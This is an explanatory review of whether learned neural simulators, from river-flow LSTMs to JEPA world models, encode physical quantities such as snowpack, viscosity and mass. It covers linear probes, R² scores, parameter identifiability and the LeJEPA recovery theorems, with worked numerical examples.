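# Do learned neural simulators recover physically meaningful internal variables?

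## Learned simulators and what recovering a variable means

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on data to predict how a physical system evolves, such as a river, the atmosphere or the scene in front of a robot's camera. Engineers build a conventional simulator from equations, so its variables have names and a user can print the velocity or pressure at any moment. A learned simulator instead has a hidden state, a vector of unlabeled numbers that the network computes between input and output. Researchers have looked for physical quantities among these numbers, and one of the early cases comes from hydrology.

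### A river-flow network with a snow cell

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained recurrent networks to predict river flow from weather, one for each of two river basins. In one basin more than half the precipitation fell in freezing weather, and the other had no snow. Each network was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of memory cells, ten in this case, from each step to the next. It took in a year of daily precipitation, sunshine, vapour pressure, and lowest and highest temperature, and predicted the river's flow on the last day. Neither network ever received data on snow or soil water.

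Hydrologists usually describe a basin as a set of stores that fill and drain, such as the snowpack, the upper soil and the groundwater. The team therefore correlated each memory cell with three such stores over the test years. In both basins, several cells correlated strongly with the soil and groundwater stores, and in the snowy basin some correlated with snow. The team then traced which inputs changed the cell that best matched snow. Precipitation raised its value and sunshine lowered it, and the weather affected it only at temperatures around or below freezing, which is how a snowpack behaves.

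This is suggestive, but the design leaves much open. The data set had no measurements of the stores, and the team took them from a conventional hydrological model, so the match is between the internals of two models. They did not check how well the weather record alone, or an untrained network with the same wiring, would track the same stores. These comparisons matter because almost anything that builds up over the winter and fades by summer will correlate with snow, and because ten cells and three stores give thirty chances of a good match. They also did not alter the snow cell to see whether the predicted flow changed. The groundwater store showed up more strongly in the basin where groundwater supplies the smaller share of the flow, which is the opposite of what one would expect, and they could not explain why.

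Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, also picked out the LSTM features that correlated best with the stores, but they used 200 years of output from a conventional model, so they knew the stores' true values. The features resembled the stores loosely, and the "snow" feature faded much more gradually than the snowpack did. When they fed the flow network separate estimates of soil water and snowpack, its error on test years fell from 0.72 to 0.50. A network that already represented both stores accurately should have gained much less.

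### Probes and R²

Both studies compared the stores with one cell at a time, but a network can spread a quantity over many cells. Researchers usually read such a quantity with a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts a known physical quantity from the network's hidden state. The network is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the probe is fitted.

Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that a regression on some runs gives the rule speed = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1. Four frames from other runs then test the rule:

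| h₁ | h₂ | Probe's reading (m/s) | True speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The score, R², compares the probe with a baseline that always predicts the mean speed, 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 for the probe and 5 for the baseline, so R² = 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9, which means the probe explains 90% of the variance. A perfect probe scores 1, one no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Hydrologists apply the same formula to river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency.

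Many studies report a correlation, r, which is a less strict measure than R². In the example, r is 0.96. If every reading were 1 m/s too high, r would still be 0.96, but R² would drop to 0.1.

The difference matters for the main follow-up to the river-flow study, *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (2022). Lees, Reece and colleagues trained one LSTM on 669 British catchments and fitted linear probes to soil moisture at four depths and to snow, again taking the target values from a model-based reconstruction. The median correlations for soil were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77 from the top layer down, and 0.84 for snow in the 33 snowiest catchments. The snow correlation corresponds to about 71% of the variance (0.84 squared), not the 84% they report. Their soil probe also tracked changes in each catchment's soil moisture but missed its average level, an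 error that does not affect the correlation. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that the cells of a network required to conserve water track soil moisture well over time but much less well from place to place.

As a control, Lees and colleagues paired the hidden states of one catchment with the soil of another. The correlations fell from between 0.84 and 0.90 to between 0.68 and 0.76, so much of the match seems to come from weather that British catchments share. They did not report a regression on the weather alone. *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a regression on past rain for a different kind of model in the southern Great Plains of the United States. The regression reached a correlation of 0.79 with soil sensors, and a probe on the model's hidden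 state reached 0.82. This does not settle the British case, but it shows that a probe can do only slightly better than a regression on the inputs.

A single R² can also average over very different variables. *PhyLatent* (2026), a study of world models for robots, reports an overall R² of 0.74 for a baseline model and 0.87 for its own. When the results are broken down by target, nearly all of the gain comes from the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, where R² rises from 0.65 to 0.98. The two models score nearly the same for the object that the robot handles (0.78 and 0.79).

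### Three families of simulator

What there is to recover depends on what the network receives in the first place.

Some learned simulators step a known state forward. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) treats every particle of water, sand or goo as a node linked to its neighbours. The input for each particle is its position, its last five velocities and its type of material. The network passes messages along the links and outputs an acceleration for each particle, which a fixed rule turns into the next velocity and position. Finding velocity inside this network would not show that the network had recovered it, because velocity is in the input, but finding the force between two particles could, because force is not. Neural operators step fields forward, mapping a whole flow at one time to the flow at a later time, and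 learned weather models step a gridded atmosphere of winds, temperatures and pressures.

A world model is a learned simulator of an environment, often one that takes actions as input and is used for planning. Latent world models start from observations of the environment, such as camera images, that do not directly give its state. An encoder compresses the observations into a hidden state, and a predictor moves that hidden state forward in time. Developers train such models in two main ways. With reconstruction, a decoder has to turn the hidden state back into the observation. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts the hidden state of a future or masked input, and needs an additional mechanism to stop the encoder from giving every input the same vector. The river-flow LSTM is most similar to latent world models, since it carries forward a hidden state of a basin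 without receiving data on the basin's snow.

Video models generate future frames, usually from earlier frames or a text prompt, and rarely output anything like a physical state. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of 200 papers on generative world models, lists this as a structural gap in most kinds of model. *WorldBench* (2026) estimates gravity, friction and viscosity from the motion in generated videos, but this tests only the output and doesn't show what the hidden state contains.

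### State variables, derived quantities and hidden parameters

State variables, such as position and velocity, describe the system at a given moment and change over time. Position is often visible in one frame, but inferring velocity takes at least two.

Derived quantities can be calculated from the state with a formula, which sometimes includes a constant such as mass. Examples are force, energy and enstrophy, which comes up often in work on fluids. Enstrophy is half the squared vorticity, averaged over the whole flow, where vorticity measures how fast the fluid spins at a point. It is much higher in a flow full of strong eddies than in a smooth, even stream.

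A hidden parameter is a physical quantity, such as viscosity, mass or drag, that stays constant during a run but can't be read from any single frame. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) includes a robot arm that pours liquids as thin as water or as thick as honey. The right movement depends on the liquid's viscosity, which the model has to infer.

The three kinds are not equally hard to find. In an unforced two-dimensional flow, energy decays at a rate of twice the viscosity times the enstrophy. Two frames are therefore enough, in principle, to work out the viscosity, while one frame gives at best a hint. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) probed networks on such flows. Probing an untrained network for the logarithm of enstrophy already gave an R² of 0.73, because enstrophy is a fairly simple statistic of the input velocity field, and a trained JEPA reached 0.93. For the logarithm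 of viscosity, read from two frames, the untrained network scored 0.48 and the trained one 0.46. A good score on a derived quantity is therefore little reason to expect that a network has also recovered a hidden parameter.

### What "the model has learned viscosity" can mean

The sentence can make at least five different claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read viscosity from the hidden state | Fit a probe and score it on held-out runs |
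| Prominent | Viscosity dominates the main directions of the hidden state, so one can find it without labels | Extract those directions without labels, then compare them with viscosity |
| Used | The model's forecasts depend on viscosity, correctly or not | Change what the hidden state carries about viscosity and compare the forecasts |
| Steerable | Moving the hidden state along some direction makes the output flow thicker or thinner and breaks nothing else | Make the move and measure the whole output |
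| Identifiable | The data and the training objective determine viscosity, up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation | Argue it mathematically, and check whether separately trained models agree |

Accurate prediction establishes none of these. A network trained only on water can build water's viscosity into its weights and predict very well, even though nothing in its hidden state varies with viscosity. The problem remains when the quantity varies. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network on two discs that drift at constant speed, seen as a one-dimensional strip of pixels. Eight numbers, the positions and velocities, describe this world completely, but the task does not require a predictor to represent them. Their network appears to work by shifting its recent frames along and refining a picture of the next one.

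Good forecast scores can also hide a physical error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HydroTuring*, fitted two simple conventional models to the same river record. One conserves water, and the other sends 15% of it to a sink that is missing from its outputs. They scored 0.97 and 0.93 respectively on the Nash–Sutcliffe scale, where a common guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. The team also ran eleven physical tests on a released flood-forecasting LSTM, which failed six. In storms scaled up to ten times the largest in the record, only 35 of 526 mm of added rain ran off, although the soil in the test could hold no more than 320 mm. The team had to approximate some of the network's inputs, so the operational system may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a soil-like store inside an LSTM does not necessarily fill up the way soil does.

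Li, Qi and colleagues trained three versions of a land-water model that forecast satellite signals about equally well, but the variable meant to hold soil water behaved differently in each. In the full version, it matched ground sensors with a correlation of 0.82. The second version replaced the physical description of the satellites' sensors with a neural network, and the correlation fell to 0.32, though a probe could still find soil water in the hidden state as a whole. The third version used a generic recurrent network to move the state forward. Its variable tracked the ground sensors well (0.81), but after a simulated heavy storm on a single grid cell, soil moisture rose by only 0.002, compared with 0.108 at the sensors after natural storms of that size. When the same storm covered the whole region, the third version responded about as much as the sensors do, while the full version responded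 too weakly.

One of these claims can also be true when another is false, so each needs its own test. Modgil added a common regularizer, a training term that spreads information across the hidden state, to a network that reproduces velocity fields. Enstrophy became easier to decode, with the probe's R² rising from 0.86 to 0.93, but less prominent, with its correlation with the hidden state's main directions falling from 0.86 to 0.52. In other networks, Modgil found a direction that tracked the balance between large and small eddies almost perfectly, but moving the hidden state along it barely changed the output.

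Whether a model uses a variable is a separate question from whether a probe can read it. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) compares what a probe can read with what the forecasts depend on, in a simulated world of objects that differ in mass and drag. In the models it tests, the predicted effect of a push varies with mass only a quarter as much as it should, and the forecast of motion after release hardly varies with drag. A failed attempt at steering does not show that a model ignores the quantity. Brodjian and colleagues could not steer their disc model along the directions of their probes, but the prediction changed as it should when they learned a map from disc positions and velocities to hidden states and wrote its output into the network.

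Unlike the other four, identifiability concerns the data and the training objective, and no single trained network can establish it. If all the objects in a data set fall freely in a vacuum, heavy and light ones move alike, and no amount of training will recover their masses. Agreement between training runs suggests that a variable is identifiable but does not prove it. Separately trained copies of the full land-water model agreed on the soil-water field with a typical correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for copies of the version without the physical sensor description.

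## Checking whether the data determine the variable

A probe can score badly on a variable because the network failed to represent it or because the observations don't determine it. The second problem doesn't depend on the network, so researchers can check for it before training one. Engineers have studied this problem for more than fifty years in system identification, the field concerned with estimating a system's constants from measurements.

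### Structural and practical identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if different values of it cannot produce the same observations, given the sensors and the excitation. Excitation is the motion the experiment puts into the system, such as pushes, collisions or swings. Martinez, Strikwerda and Wan (2026), in *Excitation and Identifiability in the 2D Navier-Stokes equations*, credit the control theorists Åström and Bohlin with introducing both ideas.

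*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) defines parameters as identifiable if different parameter values always give different probability distributions over the data. One of its counterexamples is the curve θ₁exp(θ₂x + θ₃). For any θ₂, setting θ₁ = 2 and θ₃ = 0 gives the same curve as θ₁ = 1 and θ₃ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the data can determine θ₁exp(θ₃) but not θ₁ and θ₃ separately. In another, exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t), the data determine the two decay rates but not which is θ₁ and which is θ₂.

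These failures are structural, meaning that even unlimited, noise-free measurements would not remove them. Practical identifiability concerns the finite, noisy data one actually has. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) counts a parameter as practically identifiable if its confidence interval is finite, and recommends a test that distinguishes structural from practical failures. The test involves fixing the parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and plotting the error of the best fit. If the plot is completely flat, the problem is structural. If the error rises on one side only, the data give a bound on the parameter but not a value, and the problem is practical.

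Practical and structural failures need different remedies, as *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) points out. More measurements of the same kind can fix a practical failure, but a structural one requires a new sensor, a known starting state or a different choice of parameters. A bigger network doesn't fix a structural failure either. In *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, Alsammani (2026) notes that attaching a neural network to a set of equations leaves their structural failures in place.

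### Drag and mass from a glide

Suppose that an object glides across a surface and that the drag force is proportional to its mass times its velocity, so that

m dv/dt = −γmv.

The mass m cancels from both sides, so v(t) = v(0)exp(−γt). If the speed falls from 2 to 1 m/s in 2 s, the drag coefficient γ is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35 per second. A 1 kg object and a 10 kg object with this coefficient glide identically, so the mass cannot be inferred from any number of glides.

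A short push determines the object's mass if the impulse (force times duration) is known. For example, if an impulse of 0.6 N s adds 0.3 m/s to the speed, the mass is 0.6/0.3 = 2 kg. Video alone is not enough, because the same footage would fit a 4 kg object that received 1.2 N s. The camera's scale must also be known, because the calculation uses speed in metres per second, whereas the glide requires only the ratio of two speeds.

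The drag law also affects what the glide determines. If the drag force is −cv, with c independent of the mass, the same glide gives c/m = 0.35 per second but does not determine c. Calculating c, which is 0.69 kg/s, also requires the mass from the push. Anyone probing a simulator trained on such glides should therefore look for c/m.

Gu and Yan (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Closure*, find the same ambiguity in a simulator of mechanical linkages that learns separate terms for mass, potential energy and the effect of the motor. Multiplying all three terms by the same number leaves every acceleration unchanged, so fitting the motion cannot determine the masses in kilograms. When they supplied the geometry and a calibrated motor torque, a regression on exact simulated states recovered the masses to about one part in a million.

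### An orbit around a fixed sun

The gravitational force on a planet of mass m at distance r from a sun of mass M is GMm/r², where G is the gravitational constant. Dividing by m gives the planet's acceleration, GM/r², which doesn't depend on m. For a circular orbit at speed v, this acceleration equals v²/r, so GM = v²r. The Earth moves at about 2.98 × 10⁴ m/s at a distance of 1.496 × 10¹¹ m, which gives GM ≈ 1.33 × 10²⁰ m³/s². Doubling M and halving G would produce the same orbit.

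Astronomers face this limit with the Sun. They know its GM to about one part in ten billion, but G only to about two parts in a hundred thousand, so they know its mass in kilograms no more precisely than G. For a learned simulator of single orbits, the data determine the planet's acceleration but not the force on it. A probe for force can succeed only if the planet's mass is the same in every run or can be inferred from something else in the input.

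When several bodies pull on each other, however, their trajectories can determine their relative masses. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a graph network trained on 30 years of trajectories of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. A search for a simple formula that matched the network's learned force function led to Newton's law of gravitation, and refitting the masses with that formula gave a nearly perfect match to the known relative masses. The pull of each body on the others fixes G times its mass, and hence the ratio of any two masses, but multiplying every mass by ten and dividing G by ten would leave all the trajectories unchanged. Even the relative mass of a small moon may be impossible to determine in practice, because its pull on the other bodies can be too weak to measure.

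### Viscosity from a decaying flow

The energy-decay rule from the previous section is dE/dt = −2νZ, with energy E, enstrophy Z and viscosity ν. Suppose E falls from 1.000 to 0.992 in 0.04 time units while Z is about 5. The energy falls at a rate of 0.2, so ν ≈ 0.2/(2 × 5) = 0.02.

These numbers resemble the flows that Modgil simulated, with frames 0.04 time units apart and viscosities from 0.003 to 0.05. Even a structurally identifiable parameter can be hard to recover from such data. If the measured drop in energy is uncertain by 0.001, the viscosity estimated at 0.02 could be anywhere from 0.0175 to 0.0225, which is tolerable. At the lowest viscosity, the drop is only 0.0012, and with the same uncertainty the viscosity could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0055. A longer interval between frames would help, because the drop grows while the measurement error stays the same.

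The calculation assumes that nobody is stirring the fluid. In a stirred flow the energy can hold steady at any viscosity, so the calculation also requires the stirring force.

It also assumes known units. Viscosity has units of length squared over time, so a film without a scale bar or a frame rate cannot determine it. With lengths in metres and times in seconds, ν = 0.02 means 0.02 m²/s. With lengths in centimetres, it means 0.000002 m²/s, about twice the viscosity of water. The film does determine the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by viscosity. With a typical speed of 1.4 and eddies of size 0.5, it is 1.4 × 0.5/0.02 = 35 in any units.

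### The order of the checks

All three examples start from the equations and end with a combination of parameters. That is the first of four steps:

| Step | What to do | If the answer is disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Combination | Work out which combination of parameters the observations fix | Probe for that combination, or add a sensor |
| 2. Excitation | Check that the data contain the motion that reveals it | Collect runs with that motion |
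| 3. Recovery reference | Train a supervised estimator on the same observations and score it on held-out runs | Try a better estimator or more data before blaming the observations |
| 4. Hidden state | Probe the simulator and compare the score with the reference | Look for the cause in the simulator or the probe |

### Data without the revealing motion

When a robot only pushes an object slowly across a table, the data lack the excitation needed to separate the object's mass from its friction coefficient. *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties* (2020) describes a method that fits the mass and friction coefficient of each part of an object to its observed motion. If all the pushes are slow enough for inertia not to matter, the method finds the product of the two values accurately, but the separate values can be far off. For example, a 2 kg object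 with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 4 kg object with a coefficient of 0.25 both resist with 9.8 N. Letting the object slide freely would tell them apart, since the first slows down at 4.9 m/s² and the second at half that rate.

The fitted model still predicts slow pushes well, so the problem would not show up in its forecast error. But the model could fail as soon as a robot pushes faster. Preston and colleagues warn more generally that a parameter that is unidentifiable and unimportant in the training conditions can become critical when someone uses the model in other conditions.

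Sometimes the motion gives only a bound on a variable. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017) finds that some collisions carry too little information to estimate friction. If the surfaces stick together during contact, the predicted outcome is the same for any friction coefficient above the value needed for sticking.

For video, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics from Video*, work out how much motion is needed to determine the constants of an object that obeys z″ + γ₁z′ + γ₀z = 0. Here z is the object's position, γ₁ sets the damping and γ₀ the stiffness, both relative to mass. A network reading raw frames chooses its own coordinate for position, and in a warped coordinate the wrong constants might fit. They prove that this cannot happen if the object passes through each position in some range at least three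 times, at three different velocities. An object that swings back and forth while slowly losing speed does so within two periods, so one clip is enough. With heavier damping, the object returns to rest without oscillating, and they need three clips with different motions. The proof assumes that the frames change only because the object moves. In their tests on synthetic video, the estimates remained accurate despite background noise and camera shake, but stronger disturbances that varied over time could make them very inaccurate.

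Martinez and colleagues prove a comparable result for viscosity in two-dimensional flow, a problem that *Determining the viscosity of the Navier-Stokes equations* (2022) had also addressed. They assume that an observer knows the stirring force but sees only the large-scale part of the flow and does not know its full starting state. The observer runs a second simulation with a guessed viscosity, keeps nudging its large scales towards the observed ones, and looks for the guess that leaves the smallest mismatch. With enough observed detail and strong enough nudging, every candidate answer falls into one of two cases. If the second simulation's total enstrophy responds to viscosity by more than a certain threshold, the candidate's error has an explicit bound, which shrinks as the observer sees finer scales. Below the threshold, the flow hardly responds to viscosity, and the observer can detect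 this.

### The recovery reference

Few data sets for learned simulators come with such a theorem. The practical substitute is a recovery reference, the score of a supervised estimator trained on the true parameter values to predict the parameter from the same observations the simulator receives. Preston and colleagues recommend a closely related check, which is to simulate data with a known parameter value, "forget" the value and try to infer it from the data.

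*What Can Latent World Models Know?* reports such references for its world of pushed objects, where drag follows the law in the glide example. The estimator was a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a recurrent network, that read 16 time steps at once. On pure glides, it recovered drag with an R² of 0.99 from the camera frames alone. On stretches with contact between the finger and the object, which rarely include a free glide, it reached 0.14 from the frames and the commands to the finger. Adding touch and the finger's own motion raised this to 0.41. Even with the object's exact position and velocity, it reached only 0.63. A probe on one of the world models scored 0.12 for drag on these stretches, which should be compared with 0.41 rather than with a perfect score of 1.

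The reference is the measured performance of one estimator, and a better estimator could exceed it. The upper bound is the score of the best possible estimator, which for each set of observations would give the average parameter value among all runs that could have produced them. This score usually can't be computed, and an actual estimator can fall short of it because it is too simple or has too few examples. On the contact stretches, a penalized linear regression scored 0.03 for mass, while the GRU scored 0.71 from the same inputs. Anyone who had tried only the regression might have concluded that the observations contain no information about mass.

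The GRU's scores are not the highest achievable either. A linear probe on a world model trained with the true parameters as extra targets scored higher than the GRU on all three parameters, with 0.73 against 0.71 for mass, 0.46 against 0.41 for drag and 0.92 against 0.78 for contact stiffness. This was a single training run, but the gap for stiffness is large. The world model was trained on 4,000 episodes and the GRU on at most 1,600, which may explain part of the difference.

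A high reference score therefore shows that the observations carry information about the parameter, while a low one could be due to either the observations or the estimator. When the score is low, it helps to return to the equations. For glides, applying the formula from the first example to each pair of successive frames gives a score of 1.00 with the simulator's exact speeds and 0.96 with speeds measured from the images, so the small loss comes from measuring the speeds.

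A high reference can also mislead when parameters are correlated in the data. Suppose the heavier objects in a data set also have more drag. An estimator could then predict mass from glides alone, even though the glide equation does not contain mass, but it would fail on new objects without that correlation. Checking the equations first guards against this error, as does varying the parameters independently in simulated data sets.

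### Judging the hidden state

If the reference score is high, a low score on the hidden state points to a problem with the simulator or the probe. Gu and Yan found a case where the simulator's design was at fault. Friction opposes motion, so a linkage in the same position under the same torque accelerates differently when moving forwards than when moving backwards. Their test data contained this difference, but the simulator predicted identical accelerations in all 292 pairs for each type of friction. Its equations include no force that depends on the direction of motion, so it could not have learned friction from any amount of data.

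Modgil's viscosity result is harder to interpret. The JEPA's score of 0.46 was no better than an untrained network's, even though the stored frames determine the viscosity, which one of the flow solver's tests recovers from them. Another network, trained to predict the velocity field, reached 0.71 with the same kind of probe. Viscosity depends on a small difference in energy between two frames, divided by the enstrophy, and a linear probe may miss such a relation even when the hidden states contain the information needed to compute it. The score of 0.46 therefore shows that viscosity is hard to read linearly from this JEPA, but the network may still have retained it.

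## What training can fix about a hidden state

Training may not give a variable its own coordinate in the hidden state, even when the data determine the variable and the network keeps all the information about it. A prediction loss depends only on the predictions, so two hidden states that lead to the same predictions have the same loss.

### A perfect predictor with no velocity coordinate

Suppose that a puck glides without friction, and that across a data set its position x and velocity v are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in suitable units. One network stores x and v. Another stores their normalized sum and difference,

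s = (x + v)/√2 and d = (x − v)/√2.

If frames are one time unit apart, x grows by v each frame and v stays the same. The second network can make the same prediction by adding (s − d)/2 to both of its numbers. For x = 3 and v = 1, it stores 2.83 and 1.41, adds 0.71 to each, and gets 3.54 and 2.12. Their sum divided by √2 is 4, the correct new position.

The two networks make the same predictions at every step, so they have the same forecast error, however it is measured. But neither of the second network's coordinates, s and d, is velocity. Each has a correlation with v of 0.71 in absolute value, so each explains half the variance in v. A linear probe still recovers velocity perfectly, because v = (s − d)/√2, but a search for a single matching cell, as in the river-flow studies, would find two mediocre matches.

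### Levels of ambiguity

Training objectives differ in how much of this freedom they leave. The table lists four levels, from most freedom to least, each with an example of what a network might store in place of x and v. Here and below, "rotation" includes mirror images.

| Ambiguity | Example of a hidden state | What a user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | x and v + x² | Recover both variables with a nonlinear decoder |
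| Invertible linear map | x + 2v and v | Read both variables exactly with linear probes |
| Rotation | (x + v)/√2 and (x − v)/√2 | Also measure distances between states |
| Order and sign | −v and x | Read each variable from a single coordinate |

The difference between the top two rows matters most for probing. If x and v are independent and Gaussian, the best linear probe for v in the top row has an R² of only 1/3, although the hidden state determines v exactly. Even in the bottom row, someone has to compare the coordinates with known quantities to find out which coordinate is velocity.

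### Why independence is not enough

Looking for statistically independent coordinates does not remove the ambiguity when the observations can be a nonlinear mixture of those coordinates, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (1999). Independent component analysis looks for such coordinates, and can separate the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones, which add the voices together linearly. A camera, however, turns positions and colours into pixels in a highly nonlinear way.

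One can construct independent variables from any data. For example, given two observed numbers, a and b, one can replace a with its percentile among all samples, and b with its percentile among the samples that have the same a. The second percentile is uniformly distributed whatever the value of a, so the two percentiles are independent. Starting from b instead generally gives a different independent pair.

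For example, suppose the observations are a = x and b = v + x², with x and v independent. Starting from a gives the percentiles of x and v, which is the right answer. Starting from b gives the percentile of v + x², which mixes x and v, plus a second variable. The two recovered variables are independent in both cases, so independence alone cannot identify the right answer.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Disentanglement is the attempt to train a network so that each coordinate carries one factor, such as an object's shape or colour. Suppose a model explains a set of images with two independent factors. One can build a second model by using percentiles to convert each factor to a standard Gaussian, taking the normalized sum and difference, and converting the results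 back. Two independent standard Gaussians have a circularly symmetric joint distribution, which this mixing leaves unchanged. The new factors are therefore independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both old factors. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces exactly the same images, so no number of unlabeled images can show which model has the true factors.

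The rotation can also vary from point to point. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) uses a map that rotates each point about the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from it, with half a turn at distance 1 and a full turn at distance 2. This map preserves the distribution of a round Gaussian cloud but bends straight lines through it into spirals. Requiring a hidden state to be Gaussian would therefore not stop a network from storing a state scrambled in this way.

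These negative results apply to samples with no order or context. Extra structure can remove the ambiguity, as the known form of the equation of motion did in Wang and colleagues' video result. JEPAs get another kind of structure from training on pairs of related observations, such as nearby frames.

### The world and the objective in the LeJEPA theorems

Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA, a version of the JEPA, in 2025. The theorems of Klindt and colleagues concern a world with N variables, which an unknown process turns into observations such as images. Training uses pairs of observations, for example two frames of a video. The theorems assume that the variables are independent of each other and that each has the same distribution in both observations. They also assume that each variable's next value depends on no other variable and equals some function of its current value plus noise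 that is independent of that value.

The main theorem makes this more specific. Every variable has a standard Gaussian distribution and changes according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1, the same for all variables. With ρ = 0.9, the variable keeps 0.9 of its value and receives noise with a variance of 0.19. Its own variance stays at 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, and its correlation from one frame to the next is ρ.

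LeJEPA trains an encoder to give two successive frames similar hidden states. The basic version has no predictor and compares the two hidden states directly. A regularizer keeps the distribution of hidden states close to a standard Gaussian, since otherwise the encoder could give every frame the same vector. For a coordinate with variance 1, the mean squared difference between frames is 2 − 2r, where r is its correlation between frames. Training therefore favors coordinates whose values correlate as strongly as possible from one frame to the next.

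### Why curved features lose

In the Gaussian world, some functions of a variable lose this correlation faster than others. For a given z, the average of z′² is ρ²z² + 1 − ρ², so the average of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). The quadratic function z² − 1 is therefore multiplied by ρ² on average, while z is multiplied by ρ.

The same pattern holds for the Hermite polynomials, a series that begins z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. The polynomial of degree d keeps a correlation of ρ to the power d. Polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated with each other, both within a frame and between frames. Any feature with finite variance is a sum of such polynomials, with products of them when there are several variables. Its correlation between frames is therefore

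w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

where w₁ is the share of its variance that is linear, w₂ the share that is quadratic, and so on.

Suppose ρ = 0.9 and a feature's variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic. Its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, against 0.9 for a purely linear feature. Any curvature lowers the correlation, so the optimal feature is linear. Mixing variables does not lower the correlation, however, since the normalized sum of two variables also has a correlation of exactly 0.9.

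### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 follows from this argument. In the Gaussian world, the loss is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and the encoder reaches this minimum only if its hidden state is a rotation of the true variables. The sum-and-difference network would reach it, but a network that stored v + x² would not.

Theorem 2 concerns which worlds allow such a guarantee. Among worlds that meet the general assumptions, if every optimal encoder is linear, then the variables must be Gaussian. The proof treats a variable that moves in small random steps of constant average size. Its most persistent feature always rises or falls steadily with the variable, so the encoder at least preserves the order of its values. For that feature to be a straight line, the probability density p of a variable with mean 0 must satisfy

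d(log p)/dz = −cz

for some positive constant c. Integrating gives log p = −cz²/2 plus a constant, which is the Gaussian. With any other distribution, the best encoder stores a curved version of the variable, and a linear probe will lose some of it.

Gaussian variables are necessary for the guarantee but not sufficient. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a variable that flips its sign whenever it is between −1 and 1, then shrinks and receives noise as before. Its distribution remains Gaussian, but the Hermite argument no longer applies.

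Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and Theorem 3 limits the damage. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder, and let ε measure how far the coordinates are from being uncorrelated with variance 1. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation of the true variables matches the hidden state with a mean squared error of at most

D + (ε + D)².

For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, this gives D = 0.018/0.18 = 0.1 and a bound of 0.11. A coordinate whose variance is 90% linear and 10% quadratic has exactly this excess loss, and its actual error is 0.103, so the bound is quite tight here. If ρ were 0.99, the same excess loss would give a bound of 1.74, which is uninformative for a variable with variance 1. The bound still assumes the Gaussian world, so it covers imperfect training but not variables with other distributions. Computing δ requires ρ, which is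 known in a simulation but usually not for real video.

### Tests inside and outside the assumptions

In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear regression from the hidden state recovered up to 2,048 variables with an R² above 0.999. Recovery was best for Gaussian variables, as Theorem 2 predicts, and fell as the distribution became less Gaussian. Heavy tails reduced recovery less with LeJEPA's regularizer than with one that only makes coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance.

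A more realistic test used images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When Klindt and colleagues drew the joint angles from the Gaussian world with ρ = 0.99, the hidden state gave an R² of 0.95. They then took the angles from the movements of a trained controller, which are neither Gaussian nor equally fast in both joints:

| Frames between the two images | R² for shoulder angle | R² for wrist angle |
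|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With the same arm and camera, results therefore differed greatly depending on how the arm moved and how far apart the paired frames were. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since the team tested every encoder on images with Gaussian angles, a different mix of poses from the controller's. The test also did not cover velocity, because the only variables were the two angles, both visible in a single image.

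The theorems assume that the hidden state has exactly as many coordinates as the world has variables. With eight variables and four coordinates, the encoder kept four combinations of the variables nearly intact and lost the rest, so the overall R² was 0.49. With 16 coordinates, R² was 0.99. Adding a predictor, which the JEPAs used for robots have, made little difference in the Gaussian world. Recovery was 0.989 without one, 0.987 with a linear predictor and 0.988 with a small neural network. The theorem does not cover encoders trained with a predictor, and a flexible predictor could in principle compensate for a warped hidden state.

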